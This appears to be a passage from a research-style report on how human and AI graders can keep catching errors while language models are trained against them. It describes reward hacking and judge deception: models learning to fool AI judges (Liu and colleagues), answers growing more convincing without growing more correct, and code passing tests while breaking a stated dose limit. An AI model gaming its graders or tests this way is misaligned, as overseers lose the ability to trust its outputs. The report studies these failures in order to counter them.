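No study in this report rotates human experts during training. The closest test, in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), varied the grading criteria instead. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge scoring each answer against a checklist. In some runs, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so meeting a given criterion did not always earn a reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger AI judge from another company scored answers to separate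 questions, and these scores were not used in training.

In the ordinary medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Ignoring half the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

| Training of the largest model | Medical: peak | Medical: average late in training | Science: peak | Science: average late in training |
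|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at every step | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Half the criteria, redrawn at each step | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

These figures suggest that stopping in time matters more than changing the criteria. On science questions, changing the criteria raised the late score by 7 points, while stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have raised it by 17. The 17-point figure is slightly too high, because the peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements, but the difference is large. The two defences also work together, because changing the criteria slows the decline and so leaves more time to notice it.

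Yang and colleagues improved the results further by dropping criteria with similar wording together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion could not keep rewarding the same shortcut. Similarly, an organiser might rotate out graders from the same research group together, since any who stayed may have the same blind spot. The analogy is loose because a single AI judge applied all the criteria, and its own blind spots never changed. The same limit applies to *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit that picks the wording of the judge's instructions at random each time so that a model cannot adapt to one version.

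### A schedule for rotation and stopping

An organiser uses a held-out grader's verdicts only to check the training, never to reward the model. With 15 qualified people, the organiser could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, choose ten people to grade for training, three to check progress and two to test the finished model. Make sure that none of the last five has contributed verdicts to the reward model.
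2. Assign each training answer at random to one of the ten, or to one of the several who know the subfield.
3. At regular intervals, replace two of the ten with new people, have the group grade the current model's answers, and retrain the reward model on these verdicts.
4. At every checkpoint, meaning each saved copy of the model, give the three held-out graders a random sample of its answers to new questions. Mix in answers from earlier checkpoints, without saying which are which, to reveal whether the graders themselves have become stricter.
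5. Stop when the held-out graders' scores fall by more than chance would explain while the reward keeps rising, and return to the last checkpoint before the fall.

People may move from checking to training, but not the other way, because the model may already have adapted to a former training grader.

Small samples make the fifth step difficult. If held-out graders accept about 70% of answers and judge 100 from each checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a real fall of 5 points would often go unnoticed. With 400 answers from each checkpoint, the standard error is about 3.2 points. Requiring a fall at two checkpoints in a row reduces false alarms but lets exploitation continue for longer.

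A rule triggered only by a fall in held-out scores can also miss exploitation. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the answers became more convincing while their correctness barely changed. Held-out graders who were not fooled would have given roughly the same scores throughout. It therefore makes sense to pause for a closer look when the reward has risen over several checkpoints but the held-out scores have not.

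Dwork and colleagues' theory suggests telling the training team as little as possible about the held-out results. Their main method gives a held-out figure, with random noise added, only when the training and held-out results differ. Otherwise, it just confirms that they agree. Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, and the method stops when the budget runs out.

An organiser can do something similar by having a coordinator see the scores and tell the team only "continue" or "stop". With 20 checkpoints, the team can be stopped at any one of them or at none, which gives 21 possible histories, compared with over a million for 20 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. By one of the paper's arguments, the chance that a later test on the same data misleads is at most its original chance multiplied by the number of possible histories. A chance of 0.1% becomes at most 2.1% with 21 histories,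 but with a million the limit is useless. With only three held-out graders, such guarantees are loose at best, which is a good reason to keep the last two people for a single final test.

### When held-out graders miss the problem

Held-out AI judges have often given a usable signal. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward from a weak training judge peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no indication of when to stop training. Scores from a held-out panel of three stronger models peaked around the middle. An outside medical benchmark confirmed the later decline in one run, where the model had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

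They also found a signal that needs no graders. They had the model write answers with the checklist, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without it. The difference shrank as the model improved and reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs. This could help an organiser decide when to call on human graders, though it has only been compared with AI panels.

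Held-out graders can still share a fault with the training process. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge. Using the medical checklist, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and much wordier. Held-out graders should therefore judge whether an answer is correct and useful without seeing the instructions used in training.

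Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more serious failure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small AI judges to imitate a large one, used the small judges to train other models, and had the large judge check the results. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the large judge's scores eventually fell as the reward rose, so a stopping rule based on those scores would have worked. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose very high because the models had learned to deceive it, and the same rule would have let training continue.

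The large judge was a poor choice of held-out grader because the small judges had learned from its verdicts. But the same tricks worked on a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On that benchmark, a small model's creative writing ranked above that of much stronger models. Both judges came from OpenAI, which may have made them easier to fool in the same way. People might have noticed the deception quickly, so the result is most worrying for organisers who rely entirely on AI judges.

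Wang tested whether errors that fool one judge also fool another from a different company. When a model had learned to get wrong answers past the weakest judge, those answers hardly fooled the second judge. Wrong answers learned against two stronger judges fooled it to some extent. The test was small, but it fits the idea that weak judges tend to miss errors that held-out graders can catch, while errors that get past good judges are more often hard for everyone to catch.

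A different kind of check is therefore probably more useful than another held-out grader of the same kind. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing graders with two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact automatic check and a held-out judge.

### Refreshing the verdicts during training

Stopping training protects the model but also ends its improvement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a way to continue. They trained a model against an AI grader that imitated an expert until the expert's scores began to fall. They stopped, collected the expert's comments on the model's latest answers, updated the grader and resumed training.

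They tried this on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert in each task, writing a detailed critique and a score out of 100. The proxy used the same model as the one being trained.

Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, which takes on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured the share of this improvement that each method needing fewer expert judgements achieved, which they call the performance gap recovered. It measures quality as the expert scores it, not how many fewer wrong answers get through.

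| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated, training stopped at the best checkpoint | 8% | 39% |
| Expert comments used to improve the task instructions, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy given a checklist based on expert comments | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Proxy given examples of expert grading for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Proxy retrained on fewer expert critiques | about 80% | 100% |
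| Proxy retrained on more expert critiques | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting the proxy's instructions took 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training but worked poorly. On research plans, it did no better than never updating the proxy. Retraining the proxy on the expert's critiques worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer.

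The written critiques were essential. A proxy that learned only from the expert's scores failed within 200 training steps after every update, even with as much data as the best version. A proxy that learned only from the critiques recovered about 80% for stories. Human graders should therefore explain their verdicts, although this takes longer than marking a pass or fail.

Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse, so in the runs that changed only the proxy's instructions, they had the expert check 100 answers every 50 training steps. Most of the gain still came from the first update.

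Starting again from the original story model worked better. When they trained it with the proxy from the first or second update, it recovered the full improvement. It did not do so with the initial proxy, which was trained only on the original model's answers. An organiser who detects exploitation should therefore return to an earlier copy of the model but keep the new verdicts, which can train the proxy to reject such answers.

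The best results came from runs that retrained the proxy at fixed intervals, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall, so they don't test the stopping rule. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

The main limitation is that the expert was an AI model, which does not tire as a person would. Its scores were also the measure of success, so a model that exploited a blind spot in the expert's grading would have appeared to improve. The study therefore cannot show whether fresh feedback helps against errors that the expert misses. Although the feedback was fresh, the same expert model gave all of it within a task, so the study did not test the effect of changing graders.

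The method would also take a lot of time with people as graders. The smallest retrained version used 3,000 judgements before training began, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

### The cost of unfamiliar graders

Rotating graders resembles the long-standing practice of rotating company auditors. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. European Union rules generally also require the company to change its audit firm after ten. In a 2003 study for Congress, the US General Accounting Office surveyed large audit firms about compulsory changes of firm. Most expected the first year of a new audit to cost over 20% more, because the new auditors would have to learn how the company worked. Most also thought serious mistakes were more likely in the early years. The office concluded that compulsory rotation of firms might not be the most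 efficient way to improve audits.

Audit firms have a financial interest in keeping their clients, so their answers may exaggerate the cost. Audit rotation also has a different purpose, mainly to keep auditors from becoming too close to the companies that pay them. But new graders, like new auditors, lack knowledge that their predecessors gained through experience. An experienced grader may know that a certain model cites papers that do not contain the claimed result, while a newcomer has to discover it.

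A written list of the errors that hunters have found can preserve some of this knowledge. New graders can also start with a planted-error trial, and their verdicts need not count until they pass. Replacing only a few graders at a time limits the remaining loss of accuracy. If two of the ten graders are new and miss 10% of ordinary errors instead of 5%, the pool's average rises only to 6%.

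## Giving graders more time, better tools and full information

Replacing a grader helps little if the next one works under the same conditions. Graders may miss an error because they lack the material to check it, such as a cited paper or a patient's test results, or because they have too little time to use that material. They may also not know enough to recognise the error, however long they look. Brady describes a similar division in radiology, where some mistakes come from gaps in a radiologist's knowledge or reasoning and others from heavy workloads, unavailable earlier scans or inadequate clinical information.

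### Finding the cause of a missed error

Grading records rarely show why a grader missed an error. To find out, an organiser can take wrong answers that experts passed and give them to other experts of similar ability, changing one condition.

| Possible cause | What to change | Remedy if graders then catch more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing material | Supply the sources, data or records that the answer depends on | Attach them to every answer of that kind |
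| Too little time | Extend the time limit and nothing else | Set a longer limit for that kind of answer |
| Missing knowledge | Use specialists in the exact subject, with the same material and time limit | Send such answers to specialists, or teach the graders the missing point |

Some of the new graders must work under the original conditions. Experts miss errors partly by chance, so a second reader will catch some of them even under the same conditions. Suppose 400 missed errors go to four groups of graders, 100 to each. The group with the original conditions catches 20, the group with the source documents 45, the group with twice the time 24, and the specialists 38. The documents then raised the catch rate by 25 percentage points, give or take about 12. The 4-point difference for extra time could easily be due to chance. Each group should also grade some correct answers, in case the change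 only makes people reject more answers, right or wrong.

Changing one condition at a time can hide a combined effect. A long document is useless to someone with three minutes to read it, which is the reason Wen and colleagues gave for leaving the stories out of their training. A group that gets both the documents and the extra time is therefore worth adding.

Graders can also tell organisers what they lack. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 5,062 AI-written proofs with human verdicts. Its judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. An organiser could offer a "cannot judge" option and ask for the reason. This is easy to do, but it won't reveal gaps that graders are unaware of.

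In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. They then had AI judges score proofs from this set, changing only the information the judges were given. The table shows how far the judges' average scores were above or below the experts'.

| AI judge | General instructions only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
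|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |

Without help, all three judges were too generous. A correct solution barely helped DeepSeek-R1, presumably because it still had to work out which steps mattered and whether the proof contained them. The marking scheme, which listed those steps and the points for each, helped much more. Adding the reference solution to the scheme didn't help every judge. It raised the scores all three gave, which brought o3's almost level with the experts' but moved the other two judges' further away.

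The experts had used the same marking schemes, which must account for some of the agreement. An AI model had also written the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Human graders may react differently, but it seems sensible to give them a list of the steps that a correct answer needs, along with any reference solution. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the scheme as a guide, so that they would not reject a valid proof that used a different approach.

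When training continues after a remedy, it matters a great deal which cause of missed errors remains. In the running example, suppose that 70 of the 100 blind-spot errors are hard to catch because graders lack documents, and the other 30 because they lack knowledge.

Giving graders the documents cuts the pass rate for the 70 from 60% to 5%. This closes 37% of the gap before optimisation and 45% after one round, but only 12% after two rounds, because by then most of the model's errors are ones that experts lack the knowledge to catch.

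### When more time stops helping

Experts can miss errors when they check difficult material quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing AI models. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

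Phan and colleagues, who organised the exam, gave lower estimates. They put expert disagreement at 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so the rule for combining verdicts may explain part of the difference from FutureHouse's result.

None of these figures isolates the effect of time. FutureHouse also used AI to search the literature, which gave its reviewers more material. The exam kept only questions that leading AI models had failed. This filter favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. The five-minute rule made these mistakes easier to miss, but the exam's reviewers would probably have passed fewer wrong answers in an unfiltered set.

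A later check of the whole exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), took far more effort. It combined outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by the team's own experts. The team approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, some for faults other than a wrong answer. They could not settle the remaining 689 (28%) and labelled each with the kind of expertise it would need. More hours from the same people would probably have done little to settle those questions.

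A small radiology experiment tested the effect of speed more directly. Five radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal pace and 12 similar ones twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. Rushing seems to have caused more major misses, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

Slowing down beyond the normal pace appears to help much less. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, which covers 4,862 colon scans, radiologists spent an average of about 30 minutes on scans where they found nothing. Those who spent 16% longer on such scans had a detection rate about 1% higher. If that relationship held over a wider range, doubling the time would raise detection by about 5%. The radiologists were not assigned a pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful. A two-year study at a London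 teaching hospital also concluded that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

A simple model shows why the benefit levels off. Suppose a grader has the knowledge to recognise a share $c$ of errors and finds those at a steady rate, taking $\tau$ minutes on average. The chance of catching an error within $t$ minutes is then

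$$c\,\bigl(1-e^{-t/\tau}\bigr).$$

With $c$ = 70% and $\tau$ = 15, the grader catches 44% of errors in 15 minutes, 61% in 30 and 69% in an hour. A second hour adds about one percentage point. Giving that hour to another grader who can recognise half of the remaining 30% would add about 15 points.

To find the point where extra time catches few additional errors, an organiser can assign time limits at random, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, and compare the catch rates for each kind of error. Letting graders choose when to stop would give misleading results, because they spend longer on answers that are hard to judge. The right limit will also depend on the task, since a wrong unit may take two minutes to find, while checking the central step of a proof could take a day.

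### Tools that help graders check

Tools save time on steps a grader would otherwise skip. A calculator confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of formula. Running a program reveals failures only on the inputs the grader tries, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators passed many faulty programs despite being able to run tests. Citation lookup works best when it opens the exact passage cited for a claim, since a real paper may not contain the result an AI attributes to it. The grading system can log whether the grader opened that passage. Search can supply facts a grader lacks, but it may also return a widely repeated mistake, and it helps little with a result nobody has written about yet.

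Other tools show graders where to look. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017) describe a human version of this from a UK lung cancer screening trial. Radiographers, who normally take scans but do not interpret them, received training and then marked possible nodules on each scan. A radiologist accepted, changed or deleted each mark, then searched for anything the radiographer had missed.

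With the marks, the four radiologists found 90.8% of the nodules on average, up from 77.5%. False detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan, and the radiologists' reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, not counting the radiographers' work. The results varied widely among the radiologists. One went from finding 62% of the nodules to 85%, while another was already at 89% and gained only one point. A third reached 98%, but with nearly three times as many false detections as before, at 1.38 per scan.

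The radiologists' own decisions helped determine which nodules counted as real, including some that the radiographers had found first. This may have made reading with marks look better than it was. Nodules that everyone missed did not count. Still, the result suggests that pointing experts to suspicious places can help them find more, and that those who would otherwise miss the most benefit most. In grading, more false detections would mean rejecting more correct answers.

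AI drafts may save time too. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot study in which radiologists worked from simulated AI drafts, half of which contained deliberate errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in serious errors. But a pilot can easily be too small to detect a real increase, and the physicians who edited AI-drafted patient messages in the earlier trial missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

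### Over-reliance on AI help

People over-rely on AI help when it leads them to accept mistakes they would have caught alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which kinds of help cause this. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of its output.

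The table shows people's accuracy on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker itself was right on only 60.5% of them.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
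| The same, with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only aid that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A verdict with reasoning helped even more when the AI was right, but people also followed the verdict when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI's conclusion was wrong, because they left people to draw their own.

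Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and using the majority verdict of people for the other 280 sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, this method was right 89.3% of the time when people worked alone and 91.3% when they saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI by itself. Some of the people who saw the evidence had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

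As the participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence then no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Experts may be more like the practised group, so retrieved evidence may not help them. Accuracy counts both false sentences that people passed and true ones that they rejected as errors, so these results do not give a false-pass rate.

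In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report less success with help meant to guide people's checking. In their larger experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

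The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time. After their research, people in both groups had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the experiment, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. That seems plausible, because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. A grader who confirms ten of them may feel thorough without checking the claim that the conclusion depends on. Instructions should therefore ask graders to identify that claim and look for evidence against it.

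Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. Their average was also 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. With so few people this may be luck, but it suggests that a good researcher can do well without AI help.

In an earlier experiment, the same team had better results with a different kind of help. Half of the 192 participants read a chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of the other participants, but they were right more often when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. The team had not planned this comparison, and Jain and colleagues found no such benefit from opposing arguments, so the result needs another test.

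AI notes for expert graders don't have to include a verdict. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving their judges a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible gaps and missing steps. The judges, mostly former competitors at the top level of school mathematics, said it made them faster and better at finding errors. This was the right problem to target because most disagreements between judges had come from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions would not have prevented.

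To check for bias, the team compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after introducing the summaries, and found no significant difference. This rules out a large shift towards o4-mini's opinion, but a smaller shift could still matter. Suppose 3% of proofs contain an error that the summary omits, and relying on the summary raises the judges' miss rate on those errors from 20% to 60%. Agreement would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. With 500 proofs before the change and 4,500 after it, the standard error of the comparison would be about 1.7 points, so the team would probably not notice the rise.

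A better test is to show graders the notes for a random half of the answers and include planted errors that the notes do not mention. If graders catch fewer of the planted errors when they have the notes, they are relying on the notes too much.

### An order of work that keeps graders independent

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. This suggests having expert graders reach their own judgment before they see any AI advice.

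1. The grader reads the question and writes down what a correct answer must contain, then reads the AI's answer and its source documents. They record a verdict, their confidence and the step they trust least.
2. The grader sees further evidence, such as quoted passages, search results and recalculated figures, with no AI opinion attached. They confirm or change the verdict.
3. The grader sees specific objections from an AI, with no overall verdict or score. They accept or reject each one with a short reason.
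4. The grader gives a final verdict, and the system logs every change and what the grader had just seen.

The first step needs the most protection from bias. Graders have to see the answer they are judging, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that seeing it can be enough to bias them if they expect the model to be right. If graders write down the requirements before reading the answer, they can check the answer against that list. They can also use calculators, code and their own searches at this stage, because these do not reveal another model's opinion.

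People can also stick to their first verdict. In *EduPanel*, experts rarely changed their scores after seeing the AI's scores, whether those were right or wrong. Requiring graders to give a reason for rejecting each objection makes a good one harder to ignore. If the grader and the AI still disagree about a serious point, the organiser can send it to an arbitrator.

The organiser can use the log to check whether each stage helps, provided that some of the answers have known errors. Suppose graders first pass 60 of 100 wrong answers. They correctly reject 10 of these after seeing the evidence, and another 12 after seeing the AI objections. They also withdraw 6 correct rejections because the AI did not mention the error they had noticed. They end up passing 44 wrong answers, which looks like a clear improvement, but without the log nobody would know that the AI's omissions had led graders to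 pass 6 of them. The organiser should keep the same record for correct answers, since objections can lead graders to reject them wrongly.

This order takes longer than showing everything at once. The radiologists in Nair and colleagues' trial saved time by seeing the marks first, so they never made a fully independent search. An organiser could use all four steps for high-stakes answers and a random sample of the others, then compare the results with those of a shorter procedure.

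### When the assistant resembles the model being graded

An AI assistant can flag only the errors it notices. Like an AI grader on a panel, it may make the same errors as the model in training, especially if both come from the same family. Its notes will then omit the errors that graders most need help with, and graders may take the lack of a flag as a sign that the work is correct.

Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose experts without help pass 60% of blind-spot errors. An assistant's notes flag half of all blind-spot errors, and experts then pass only 10% of the flagged ones. But because they trust the notes, they pass 70% of the unflagged ones. At first the notes cut the overall pass rate from 60% to 40%. After one round of training on the accepted answers, unflagged errors make up 88% of the blind-spot errors, and the pass rate is 63%. After two rounds it is 69%, so the graders would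 do better without the notes.

That harm comes from experts relying too much on the notes. If they examined unflagged errors as carefully as before, the pass rate would approach 60% and the notes would merely stop being useful. An assistant that closely resembles the trained model might start out much worse. If it flagged only 5% of the errors and experts relied on it just as much, the pass rate would be 67% from the start.

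There is little direct evidence of how often an AI assistant misses an error because it resembles the model that made it. In Recchia and colleagues' larger experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggestions for checking them, and the suggestions did not help. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But where GPT-4's answer was wrong, they judged that at least one suggestion was likely to help, so the assistant had not completely overlooked the problem. The experiment can't show whether the suggestions failed because the same model wrote the answers, since no group received suggestions from a different model.

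Retrieved evidence can have the same weakness, because a model selects what to search for and which passages to quote. If it fails to identify a drug's possible risk in pregnancy, it will not search for a warning. Graders should be able to run their own searches, and someone should occasionally check whether the model left out evidence against the answer.

The risk is greater when an AI has already helped to select the answers. Dekoninck and colleagues withheld the summaries when they tested ways for an AI judge to choose the best of several proofs. The judge tends to choose proofs in which it finds no errors, so notes from the same model would do little to help graders find the errors that remain. For the same reason, an organiser should not use one model both to reward answers during training and to advise the people who check them.

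*HLE-Verified* illustrates how hard it can be to tell agreement from correctness. AI models helped Zhai and colleagues find doubtful questions and sometimes suggested repairs, though experts made the final decisions. After the repairs, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Good repairs would raise the models' scores, but so would repairs that matched a mistake common to many models.

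An organiser can compare possible assistants by testing each one on correct and wrong answers from the model in training, including some wrong answers that experts have passed. The test should measure what share of the wrong answers each assistant flags and how often it flags correct ones. The organiser should repeat the test with new answers as training continues.

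## Replacing expert judgement with automatic checks

For some kinds of work, a program can replace the expert in deciding whether an answer passes. An automatic check compares the answer with a specification, which states exactly what the answer must satisfy, and training can use the result directly as a reward. Fatigue and fluent writing do not affect the result. But an expert still has to write the specification, and the program will accept any answer that satisfies it, including bad answers the expert did not anticipate.

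### From an answer to a reward

The simplest check is an answer key. An expert works out the correct final answer and stores it. The model must put its final answer in a fixed place. A program then extracts that answer, converts it to a standard form (so that 0.5 matches 1/2) and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A pass guarantees only that the final answers agree. The reasoning may still be wrong, and on a question with four options, a blind guess passes a quarter of the time.

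An answer key can also be wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a set of 50 unpublished problems that physicists had solved themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched nearly 90% of their answers. When the organisers showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in those solutions. The corrected count was 49 out of 50, so most of the answers that the key had rejected were correct. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, reports a wider audit in which Yale physicists regraded leading physics benchmarks and found that the best models scored close to the maximum. Published scores had been much lower, with one leading model at 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

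Code is usually checked with unit tests, each of which runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. The research organisation Epoch AI describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, uses them. The model receives a real project's code from before a fix, along with a description of the problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything. A patch that passes both sets behaves correctly on the tested inputs but may fail on others.

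A simulation tests a design in a computer model. An engineer who wants a light bridge might specify a set of loads and a maximum stress. The program calculates the stress under each load, fails the design if any figure is over the limit, and otherwise rewards lighter designs more. A pass guarantees only that the bridge would hold in the simulator under those loads. Real traffic may produce other loads, and the simulator may be inaccurate for some designs. If it underestimates the stress in thin joints, training will favour thin joints, because they save weight and still pass.

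For some answers, later events provide the check. With a forecast, the system records the model's probability $p$ that something will happen, waits, and looks up the outcome in a source that the organiser chose beforehand. A common rule gives a reward of $1-(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

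which is smallest when $p=q$, so exaggerating does not pay in the long run.

Luck strongly affects forecasting scores in the short run. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. Whenever an event happens, which is most of the time, a forecaster who always says 90% gets a better score than an honest one who says 70%. The honest forecaster scores 0.04 better per question on average, but it takes about 84 independent questions for this lead to reach twice its standard error.

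Outcomes can reveal mistakes that a panel of experts cannot catch because everyone in the field makes them. But outcomes may take years to arrive, and they rarely show what would have happened otherwise. A patient who recovers after following an AI's advice might have recovered without it.

### When a stated requirement has no test

Suppose a hospital asks for a program that calculates the dose of a drug. The written requirement is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 mg. A programmer writes three tests, and the model returns a program that multiplies the weight by 15 without applying the 1,000 mg limit.

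| Patient's weight | Required dose | Program's result | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 150 mg | 150 mg | Yes |
| 20 kg | 300 mg | 300 mg | Yes |
| 40 kg | 600 mg | 600 mg | Yes |
| 80 kg | 1,000 mg | 1,200 mg | No |

The program passes every test but gives an adult a fifth more than the maximum dose. In training, it would earn the same reward as one that stayed within the limit. A fourth test at 80 kg would catch this mistake, and a test that compared the program's doses with the written rule for thousands of random body weights would be better.

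Even those tests cover only what the hospital wrote down. A pharmacist might know that patients with kidney disease need a lower dose, but the requirement does not mention them. If the pharmacist graded each program by hand, they could apply this knowledge at any point. With an automatic check, it has to be in the specification before training starts, so the pharmacist's judgement is still needed, but earlier.

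The pharmacist then makes each decision once instead of thousands of times. At 15 minutes each, grading 10,000 answers by hand would take 2,500 hours, so even a specification that takes several weeks to write saves a lot of work. But a mistake in the specification affects every answer. Running the check again, or on more machines, is like adding graders whose errors are perfectly correlated, so the effective panel size stays at one.

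Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. If one of the hospital's tests requires the exact message "Invalid weight", it will fail a correct program that prints "Weight must be above zero". In an audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI found this fault in tests taken from real projects. Developers had written the tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution could fail. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty in some way.

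### Passing tests and satisfying reviewers

Even sound tests leave out much of what a reviewer would look for. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgements of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev reports half to two thirds, depending on the model.

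Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them patches written by people and adjusted the AI acceptance rate for how often they accepted those. For example, if they had accepted 70% of the human patches, an AI acceptance rate of 35% would be adjusted to 50%. The overall figure of roughly half already includes this adjustment.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the original problem. A patch with clumsy code may still work, so the share of test-passing patches that were wrong was presumably lower than half. The AI agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. Current agents may well do better, but their test scores alone can't show whether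 they do.

This result is a share of the patches that passed the tests, so it also differs from the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad patches that passed. Suppose the tests pass 60 of 100 patches, and maintainers would reject 30 of those and all 40 that failed. The tests have then passed 30 of the 70 bad patches, a false-pass rate of 43%. Now suppose a stronger model gets 80 of 100 patches past the same tests, and maintainers would again reject half of those and all that failed. The model has produced 40 good patches instead of 30, but the tests have passed 40 of its 60 bad ones, raising the false-pass rate to 67%. An organiser therefore needs expert verdicts on some of the failed answers as well as the passed ones.

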